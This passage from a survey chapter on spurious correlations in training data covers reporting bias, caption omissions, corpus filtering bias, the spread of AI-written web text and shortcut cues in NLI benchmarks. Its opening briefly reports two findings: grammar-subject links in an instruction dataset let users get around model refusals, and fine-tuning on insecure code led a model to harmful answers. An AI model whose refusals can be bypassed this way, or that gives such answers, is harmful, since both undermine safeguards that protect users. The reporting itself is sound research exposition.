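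Datasets for training language models to follow instructions can also contain artifacts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models relied on links between grammatical patterns and subject areas in one such dataset, FlanV2, and that users could exploit this to get around refusals. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures: fine-tuning updates cannot separate what makes a task learnable from what merely accompanies it in the data. It applies this explanation to a known case in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

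If a model learns a shortcut during fine-tuning, removing part of the fine-tuning update may weaken it. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted the original weights of three instruction-tuned models from their fine-tuned weights, broke the difference into components and kept only the largest. On CivilComments, one of four classification benchmarks, this cut the accuracy gap associated with the shortcut by up to a factor of five while lowering overall accuracy by less than 2 points. In a control where the fine-tuning data contained only a shortcut to learn, the same trimming returned the model to roughly its original behaviour. Sun and Troitskii call the evidence preliminary, and the method requires a fine-tuning set from which the model can learn the real task.

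## What web text and captions leave out

Developers can add missing exceptions to a fine-tuning dataset, but they have little control over what people put on the web. Much common knowledge never appears on the web because writers assume readers already have it. This habit is one cause of reporting bias, and it seriously weakens the case for broad data because almost all writers share it.

### Why people leave out the obvious

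Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared facts about the world with word counts from about a trillion words of web text that Google had collected by around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and phrases such as "my head" were about a thousand times as common as phrases such as "my gallbladder".

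For crashes, they could compare the text with official statistics.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Relative to how often they happen, plane crashes received about 18,000 times as many mentions as car crashes. The text covers many years and countries, so the values in the last column mean little on their own, but the differences between rows are far too large to come from that range alone.

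Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. First, people tend to follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs but no more. They write about "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs", and they don't mention that they owned a book after paying for it. Second, people choose interesting subjects. When they report on a forest fire, they count the homes it destroyed but not the chipmunks it killed.

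Under the maxim of quantity, whether a writer states a fact depends on what the fact is. This is selection on the label, the harmful kind. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is about 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana". If nine in ten of the bananas that people wrote about were yellow, writers must have been about 39 times as likely to state the colour of a green one. Ten times as much text from the same writers would contain ten times as many mentions of both, so the ratio would not change. In terms of Meng's identity, the extra text would increase the quantity of data without improving its quality.

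Text from different writers can fill some of the gaps, since reporting bias varies by genre. A picture book for toddlers may well say that bananas are yellow. But Gordon and Van Durme argue that people rarely state some basic facts in any genre, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, because everyone learns them from physical experience.

Obvious facts can still leave indirect traces. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested deliberately searching for such constructions. Training encourages a language model to learn from them without such a search, because the model must predict how the sentence about the glass continues after "but". Counts of neighbouring words may therefore understate what a model can learn from a corpus.

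### The typical colours of objects

Colour is a convenient test because people know the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with a few (such as apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (such as shirts). They then counted how often each colour word came directly before each object's name in Google's digitised books.

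Writers stated a colour in 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20.3% for objects of any colour, as the maxim of quantity predicts. For single-colour objects, the colour stated most often in the text matched the workers' top choice only 43.9% of the time.

Paik and colleagues tested 14 language models of the time, including versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, by having them complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". For single-colour objects, the best models' colour rankings correlated more closely with the text counts (0.63 on average) than with human judgements (0.40). The researchers also trained a small network on each model's representations to extract colours, and CLIP's representations predicted the human judgements better than those of the text-only models. They concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model's understanding of language.

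That conclusion came from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models, including Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave each model an unfinished sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the 11 colours. Accuracy is the share of objects for which the model's most probable colour matched the workers' top choice. For the results below, the prompt began with five worked examples. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of these GPT-3 models, so the sizes given are outside estimates.

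| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts alone | 36.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

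The largest models' answers matched people's answers more closely than they matched the text counts. On single-colour objects, where reporting bias should be worst, the largest GPT-3 scored 82.3% and the largest PaLM 80.8%. Liu and colleagues examined ten PaLM errors and considered only one a clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red.

Without the five examples, the largest PaLM scored only 42.6%, and its answers correlated more strongly with the text counts (0.66) than with human judgements (0.46). GPT-3's answers also stayed closer to the text. The examples could not have taught the models the colours of hundreds of other objects, so they probably showed what kind of answer the question called for. The models had learned much about typical colours from text, but by default their answers reflected the way people write.

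Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the text counts are a crude standard. The counts miss sentences such as "bananas are yellow", where the colour follows the object, and they come from books rather than the models' training data. A large model may simply remember more of these direct statements. Either way, the result contradicts the claim that reporting bias prevents a model trained only on text from learning typical colours.

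### Relations, numbers and negation in captions

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion about models that combine images and text. They use Grice's maxims to predict that people who caption pictures will leave out four kinds of information. A person who photographs a cat beside a dog seldom writes which is on the left, because mentioning it would wrongly suggest that it matters. People also rarely write how many objects are in a picture, mention absent things or describe what happened before and after.

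Kamath and colleagues searched the two billion captions of LAION for keywords such as "left of", "under", "not", "before" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read 100 matches of each kind to estimate how many described something visible in the picture, since a keyword can have another meaning, as in "jeans under $25", where "under" refers to price. By these estimates, spatial relations appear in 0.1% of captions, negation in 0.1%, relations in time in 0.2% and counts in 1.7%. The spatial search covered only four phrases, so the estimate leaves out captions that use others, such as "behind" or "next to".

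These shares are small, but 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. The low proportion may matter more than the number, because the words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough for CLIP to pick the right caption from a batch. Learning what "left of" means would seldom improve the match, and a larger collection with the same proportions would not change this.

Kamath and colleagues tested models on four multiple-choice benchmarks made mostly of photographs. In the spatial test, each picture shows two household objects, and the model chooses from "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". The table shows some of their results. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open models that answer in text, and the last four models come from companies that do not publish their training data.

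| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
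| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4% | 92.3% | 42.0% | 83.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The researchers estimate that people score 100% on all four tests. The ten open models score 54 points lower on average. Six of them are versions of CLIP, which average 64 points below people, and the other four, which answer in text, average about 40 points below.

CLIP scores below chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". Each picture comes with four captions. Three negate a feature the object has, and the correct one negates a feature it lacks. A model that ignores "not" picks the caption whose named feature best matches the picture, which is nearly always a wrong answer.

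The closed models did well on spatial relations and fairly well on counting, but none exceeded 65% on negation. They date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better. Since their makers don't disclose how they collected the training data, we cannot tell whether scale or deliberate data collection produced these scores. Among the small models, Qwen2-VL and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 both have about 7 billion parameters, but Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% on spatial relations and LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6%. Size cannot explain that gap, so the cause must lie in the training data or method.

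### Extrapolating from CLIP

Kamath and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to 32 CLIP models, trained on 80 million to 2 billion LAION images. Errors on ImageNet fell steeply with more training, but more computation did not improve results on spatial relations or time. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%. Counting errors fell, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The counting test may also overstate CLIP's ability, since its pictures originally came from LAION.

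They add that a scaling law is only a hypothesis and could fail at much larger scales. The colour studies support this caveat, since Paik and colleagues drew a general conclusion from small models and results from larger models contradicted it within about a year. However, GPT-3's accuracy on colours was already rising among its smaller versions, while CLIP's curves for space and time are flat. The curves also describe only CLIP's training method. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.6% to 61.7% on spatial relations when scaled from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but improved little or not at all on the other tests.

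Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either. A CLIP model trained with them did worse on three of the four tests than one trained on English captions alone. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but the result supports this less than it seems to, because the multilingual model's counting score was 20 points lower. Shared omissions would explain a lack of improvement but not such a large drop, so the two models probably differed in other ways.

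### What happens when someone asks

If people omit these details because nobody needs them, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues had crowd workers caption the same 100 pictures using one of four sets of instructions. They took three sets from COCO (a collection of captioned photographs) and the training datasets of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, and wrote the fourth themselves. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

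| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, which request none of the four | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, which request counts and positions | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo, which request counts and positions | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues', which request all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Asking workers for counts and positions increased both but barely increased mentions of time, so each kind of information needs its own request. When workers had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, they gave more counts and positions but still no negations or relations in time. The experiment is strong evidence that people omit this information by choice rather than because it is hard to express.

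The benefit of training models on better captions is less clear. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large dataset, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 existing examples, of which 39% involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples. The gain is small, but much more data of the same kind might produce a larger one.

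### Facts and skills

The two sets of results are consistent if colours and spatial relations require different kinds of evidence. The typical colour of a carrot is a single fact, and a model can learn it from one direct statement or from many indirect ones, such as a recipe that describes a soup as carrot-coloured. It can then answer any question about the typical colour of carrots. But whether a cup is to the left of a plate varies between pictures, so a model must connect the word "left" with an arrangement of shapes. It can learn this only from pictures paired with text or other labels that mark the arrangement.

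Kamath and colleagues make a related point about how words combine. Black shoes and a black horse are visibly similar in colour, so a model that learns "black" from shoes can apply it to horses. The moments before a football match and before an exam have almost nothing visible in common, so examples of one teach a model little about the other.

Negation offers a partial test of this explanation. The language model inside LLaVA-1.5 learned from a great deal of text containing the word "not", yet the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 28.4% on the negation test, barely above chance. This suggests that learning how a word works in sentences does not guarantee that a model can apply it to a picture. The test is not decisive, because the part of the model that processes images may have failed to pass on the relevant details.

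The models' training methods also differ. A language model has to predict every word, including rare ones, whereas CLIP can ignore most of a caption. This could explain why CLIP does so much worse than the models that answer in text, but not why those models vary so widely. Molmo scored higher than LLaVA-1.5, which fits the explanation based on training data, because Molmo's data contained more counts and negations, along with coordinates that marked where objects were.

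Scale can therefore correct reporting bias when the missing fact can be inferred from other things people write. But when a skill depends on pairings that people almost never produce unprompted, collecting more captions of the same kind helps little, and developers have to request or construct the examples.

### Whose writing filters remove

Reporting bias concerns what writers omit. Developers then filter out some of the text that writers produce, and these filters affect some groups much more than others. The best-documented example is C4, whose developers deleted every page containing a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms.

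*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the pages this rule deleted. In a sample of them, only about 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others concerned medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were especially likely to be deleted, because the rule's word list included words that are offensive in some contexts and ordinary in others. The rule deleted about 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English.

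At those rates, the share of African American English among the remaining pages falls by a little over a third. It was about 0.07% of the final corpus, so it must have been about 0.1% before the rule applied. Most of the shortage therefore arose earlier, in what the crawl collected, or in other steps. These figures are rough because the software that identified dialects was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. They still show that a better word list alone would not have made the corpus representative.

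A quality filter can have a similar effect without a word list. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to prefer pages that resembled sources they trusted, including Wikipedia and books. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from student newspapers at American high schools. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not correspond to the factual accuracy of news or the literary reputation of books.

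The filter's developers used it because an unfiltered crawl contains a great deal of spam. But a classifier trained to recognise good writing from a few established sources also learns whose writing usually appears there. Filtered corpora are therefore easy to tell apart partly because they differ in who wrote them, and a larger crawl passed through the same filter will favour the same writers.

### How much of the web machines now write

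Even if a developer kept every page, a growing share of those pages would no longer record what a person chose to write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

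Software that detects such text makes mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages it flags is not the share that machines wrote. In the simplest case, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

Visokay and colleagues used a version in which the error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site. They estimated false-positive rates from pages crawled before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, and detection rates from text of known origin.

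*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, August 2026) found that 10% of English pages in a July snapshot of Common Crawl showed significant signs of AI authorship. This is much lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for pages entirely in English in August. Both studies used the same detector, Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for its errors. Correcting for them raises the 10% to about 13%, assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, roughly what Bestvater and colleagues saw on .com pages in 2021, and the 72.5% detection rate that Visokay and colleagues calculated for fully machine-written English.

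The correction therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Another part probably comes from how each team set the detector. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so their setting was more sensitive and would catch more lightly edited text. Their estimate also depends heavily on this one detector. They used a second one on English pages, but by their own calculation it was hardly better than guessing. For English pages in mid-2026, a fair range is about one in eight to one in three. The 17.0% estimate for pages without English is even less certain, because most of those pages are in languages for which the researchers had no test data.

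The share is higher among recent pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset, according to the Pew Research Center, which ran the study. Neither study covers apps, pages behind logins or sites that block crawlers, so both miss much of social media.

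### Machine-written text and the breadth of the web

Machine-written pages add text to the web but don't necessarily make it more varied. A shop owner who asks a chatbot to describe a new kettle may add a real fact about it, but the model supplies the rest from patterns it learned in earlier text and can repeat that text's omissions. Kamath and colleagues found few negations or temporal relations in LLaVA-1.5's training data, much of which GPT-4 wrote. Many of the counts and positions in the data were also wrong. Instructions can change what a model writes, as they do for people, but someone has to know what is missing and ask for it.

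The dilution argument is also weaker if many sites use the same few models, because it depends on sources having independent biases. Thousands of unconnected businesses now share some habits of style. Bestvater and colleagues compared recent pages with those from 2023 and found that long dashes were about twice as frequent, and words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament", more than twice as frequent. These habits are harmless, but the same models could spread a factual error or a stereotype just as widely. A later model would then be trained on many apparently independent sites that repeat it, and under the redundancy argument such repetition is a sign that a pattern is real.

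AI-generated text is spreading unevenly, so developers can avoid some of it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written or AI-edited text appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov domains. It is also less common on central sites, which are those that many other important sites link to. The share is 11.6% in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the least central. The two least central groups contain about 70% of all pages and account for nearly 80% of the increase since the end of 2021.

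These less central sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A developer who keeps only well-connected or institutional sites will collect less machine-written text, but will also lose the pages by dog walkers, roofing contractors and rabbit breeders that made a large crawl broader than a small one.

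## Whether large language models still use artifacts

A language model can take an NLI test without training on that test's labelled pairs, so it should have little opportunity to learn the crowd workers' habits. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether such models use the workers' cues anyway. They deleted words a human reader would need and measured how often the models still answered correctly.

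### Deleting the nouns

Suppose the premise is "The committee approved the budget on Tuesday" and the hypothesis is "The committee has never discussed the budget". Without nouns, these become "The approved the on" and "The has never discussed the". A reader can hardly tell what either sentence is about, but anyone who associates "never" with contradiction will still guess the correct label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave eight language models such pairs and asked for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. Seven models answered directly, and the eighth, Grok 4.7, always reasons before it answers. To compare systems of different ability, the researchers measured how much above-chance accuracy survived:

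share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full text − chance).

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.8% on the full text and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so without nouns the model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

Raw accuracy can mislead because language models favor a single answer when sentences are damaged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, compared with 52% of the intact pairs. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22%. Where a model reported a score for each answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this bias by subtracting that answer's average score over all pairs before picking the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's figure to 49%.

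The same test was run on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left less room for obvious cues. The shares for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 are based on raw accuracy because these models did not provide scores.

| System | MNLI accuracy, full text | MNLI share kept | ANLI accuracy, full text | ANLI share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
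| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Size made little difference between the two OLMo 3 models, which were trained on the same data. The larger one has over four times as many parameters but kept only 2 percentage points more on MNLI and 5 more on ANLI.

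Partial inputs can still contain legitimate evidence. "The slept" and "The did not sleep" probably contradict each other even though the subject is missing. A model may also already know the answer. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions with supporting passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages. A simple classifier found no useful cues in the wording of the questions, so the models were most likely using medical knowledge.

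### Memory of the benchmark or cues in the text

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised pairs from their training data even with the nouns removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for exact matches in the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the closest version with a searchable index. They found 21% of MNLI's premises there, but 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. If familiar text made pairs easier to answer without nouns, accuracy should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI.

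They also compared pairs whose premises were in the data with pairs whose premises were not, using four models, four test sets and five ways of damaging the text. The difference was statistically significant in 7 of the 80 comparisons, when about 4 would be expected by chance, and its direction was not consistent across those 7.

However, a premise alone doesn't reveal the label. To have memorized the answer, a model would need to have seen the whole pair. The search found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses, too few to test, and it would miss copies in a different format.

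A set of 368 new pairs avoids this problem. Most of the premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses for them. For 168 pairs, these models followed MNLI's instructions and examples. For another 148, the instructions ruled out familiar cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs combine sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled all the pairs without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed.

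When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept less of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (42% to 59%) than on the cue-free pairs (62% to 74%).

The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they have more nouns and verbs left, which could account for part of the reversal. Comparing only MNLI-style pairs avoids mixing the two styles. A classifier trained only on MNLI's hypotheses labelled some of these pairs correctly, which suggests that those pairs contain MNLI's cues. Removing the nouns lowered accuracy on them by 11 to 28 points less than on the rest, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight models.

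The results on MNLI itself are less consistent. When the nouns were missing, only Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models clearly did better on pairs with cues, and GPT-4o did worse. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not settle on a reason, and they cannot rule out that models with undisclosed training data memorised parts of MNLI.

Hypothesis cues also explain only part of the contrast between MNLI and ANLI. For the seven models that answer directly, the gap between the two styles of new pair averages 14 points, while the gap between MNLI and ANLI averages 33. Another part probably comes from subject matter. When numbers were deleted, the four open models kept 96% to 98% on MNLI but only 65% to 71% on ANLI. ANLI's hypotheses evidently depend more on specific details such as dates and quantities, and many of those details are nouns.

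A model that is missing the nouns has to guess, and "never" is a reasonable clue. The model may not rely on "never" when it has the whole pair. On complete cue-free pairs, the eight models scored between 93% and 98%, only 1 to 5 points below their scores on the MNLI-style pairs. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and 87.4% on the rest. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points on SNLI with a model trained on that dataset. The datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that web-trained models have learned the cues but depend on them much less than the SNLI-trained model did. The new pairs are easy, so reliance on cues might lower scores more on harder text.

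### How a model could have learned the cues

Nobody has traced how MNLI's cues reached these models, so any explanation is an inference. The models may have trained on labelled NLI data, though not necessarily on MNLI. The instruction dataset FlanV2, for example, includes a version of SNLI. This explanation is less likely for the two OLMo 3 models, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used the base versions, which had not gone through instruction training. However, developers sometimes mix instruction data into pretraining too.

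The other possibility is that ordinary text teaches a model how people write false sentences on request. The web has many quizzes, exercises and lists of myths. A model that can predict how someone would write a false sentence can also work backwards from the sentence to the label. By Bayes' rule,

P(label | hypothesis) ∝ P(hypothesis | label) × P(label).

In the new MNLI-style pairs, 39% of the contradictions contain a negation word. If 5% of the entailed hypotheses and 5% of the neutral ones also did, and the three labels were equally common, 80% of the hypotheses with a negation word would be contradictions (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.05 + 0.05)). A model could guess that a hypothesis with a negation word is a contradiction without having seen a labelled pair.

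Language models write false sentences in much the same way as crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers, and used each model to make a dataset of about 134,000 training pairs. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses was 86% to 96% accurate on the three datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

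Some of the cues also appear in text written by crowd workers. GPT-4's contradictions, like the workers', often have people sleeping, and "not" is a sign of contradiction in Mistral's. But the models repeat themselves far more than the workers do. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training set, 92% of them in contradictions, often in the phrase "swimming in a pool". A simple classifier given only ten words as input exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The prompt also introduced cues. Two of the words that mark neutral hypotheses in Llama's data, "someone" and "catch", came from the example in the instructions.

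A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's data (88%) than on SNLI itself (72%), so GPT-4 had reproduced the workers' cues in a stronger form. Of the results, this one bears most directly on the Bayesian explanation. SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with SNLI's for the same premises, and Proebsting and Poliak read thousands of examples and did not find that the models had paraphrased the originals.

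This also affects how to read the 368 new pairs, since language models wrote most of their hypotheses. The classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs and 54.3% on MNLI, so those pairs probably exaggerate MNLI's cues. The models under test may also recognise patterns in another model's writing especially easily. But the classifier scored 41.9% on the cue-free pairs, so explicit instructions can remove much of the problem.

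### Familiar statements and common words

A model can also learn a shortcut for NLI during pretraining. McKenna and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models tend to label a hypothesis as entailed if it states something they learned from their training text, whatever the premise. A model can develop this habit without training on an NLI dataset, because it is easy to confuse whether a statement is true with whether it follows from the premise.

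Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, examined a related cue, verb frequency. In four NLI datasets, verbs in the hypothesis were on average more common than those in the premise when the premise entailed the hypothesis, and less common when it did not. They split one of the datasets, Levy/Holt, into pairs where this pattern predicts the right answer and pairs where it predicts the wrong one. They tested four models on both groups, before and after fine-tuning them on other inference data. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which a model rates a randomly chosen entailed pair above a randomly chosen non-entailed pair, so guessing gives 50.

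| Model | Rule right | Rule wrong | Rule right, after fine-tuning | Rule wrong, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the models scored 8 to 14 points lower on pairs where the rule was wrong, and the largest model had the largest gap. Those pairs may simply be harder, which the study did not check with human readers. Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence of whether the models use the rule. It raised the three smaller models' scores by 7 to 18 points on pairs where the rule was right, but changed them by less than 3 points in either direction where it was wrong.

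Word frequency is partly a legitimate cue, because general words are more common than specific ones and inferences usually run from the specific to the general. For example, someone who whispers also talks. In pairs of verbs from the lexical database WordNet, the more general verb was on average about three times as common as the more specific one. A model that uses this cue will therefore often be right on new data. The cue becomes a shortcut when the model accepts an invalid inference because the hypothesis has a common verb, or rejects a valid one because the verb is rare.

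A preference for likely text causes errors outside NLI too. In "Embers of Autoregression", McCoy and other colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct output is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words, as recounted in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

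Knowing which sentences are likely would help a reader restore a message with missing letters, but it can only mislead a reader decoding an intact cipher, where the letters fully determine the answer. Like the chatbots that counted four legs on a five-legged dog, GPT-4 seems to have given too much weight to an expectation that is usually right. More web text would confirm that expectation without teaching a model when to ignore it. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current models make this mistake.

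### Grammar as a clue to the subject

Recipes and court judgments differ in both grammar and subject, and a model can use either trait to predict the other. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* found such links in FlanV2 and also tested how strongly a model learns them when the training data contain no exceptions. The researchers built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, and the wording did not indicate the subject. The template for countries used phrases such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

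Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples, then had them complete facts in the usual template, in altered versions of it, and in a template from another subject area.

| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual template, training wording | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Usual template, with antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Usual template, with random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
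| Same meaning, different grammar | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Another area's template | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Moving a fact into another area's template lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Pretraining on about 3 trillion tokens did not prevent this drop in OLMo-2. In the antonym tests, the models gave the usual answer even when the sentence stated the opposite relation. But grammar alone was not enough, since accuracy was low when random words filled the same template.

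Real instruction data contain many exceptions, so the effect should be weaker there. The researchers tested existing models for it on three tasks from FlanV2. They asked the same question with several of the dataset's templates, and labeled a template familiar if the model answered correctly and foreign if it answered wrongly. They then replaced some words with synonyms and tested again. On the tweet sentiment task, accuracy with synonyms was 85% in familiar templates and 48% in foreign ones for OLMo-2 7B, and 69% and 36% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both.

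This procedure nearly guarantees a drop. A model that fails on a template will often still fail after a few words are replaced with synonyms, whether because of the template's grammar, its length or an ambiguous instruction. CounterAnimal had a similar problem, because its creators chose the hard photographs from a model's failures. Some results also seem to come from very few prompts. Llama's scores on the sentiment task are all close to multiples of one-sixth or one-ninth, as they would be with six prompts in one group and nine in the other.

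The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they cannot confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. They tested no reasoning models. The evidence that commercial models have learned this shortcut is therefore weak, though the synthetic experiment is good evidence that models can learn it from narrow data.

### Reasoning before answering

Grok 4.7 was the exception in the noun experiment, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. These figures are weak evidence that reasoning makes a model less dependent on hypothesis cues. They come from the first 400 items of each test, and sampling error alone could move the MNLI figure by more than 10 points. The scoring may also matter. Mistral Large 3, the other model scored on raw accuracy, also had a fairly small gap, at 36% and 23%, and raw accuracy would have cut DeepSeek's MNLI figure by more than half. On the new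 pairs, Grok behaved like the other models. Without nouns, its accuracy fell 23 points less on pairs with MNLI's cues than on the other MNLI-style pairs.

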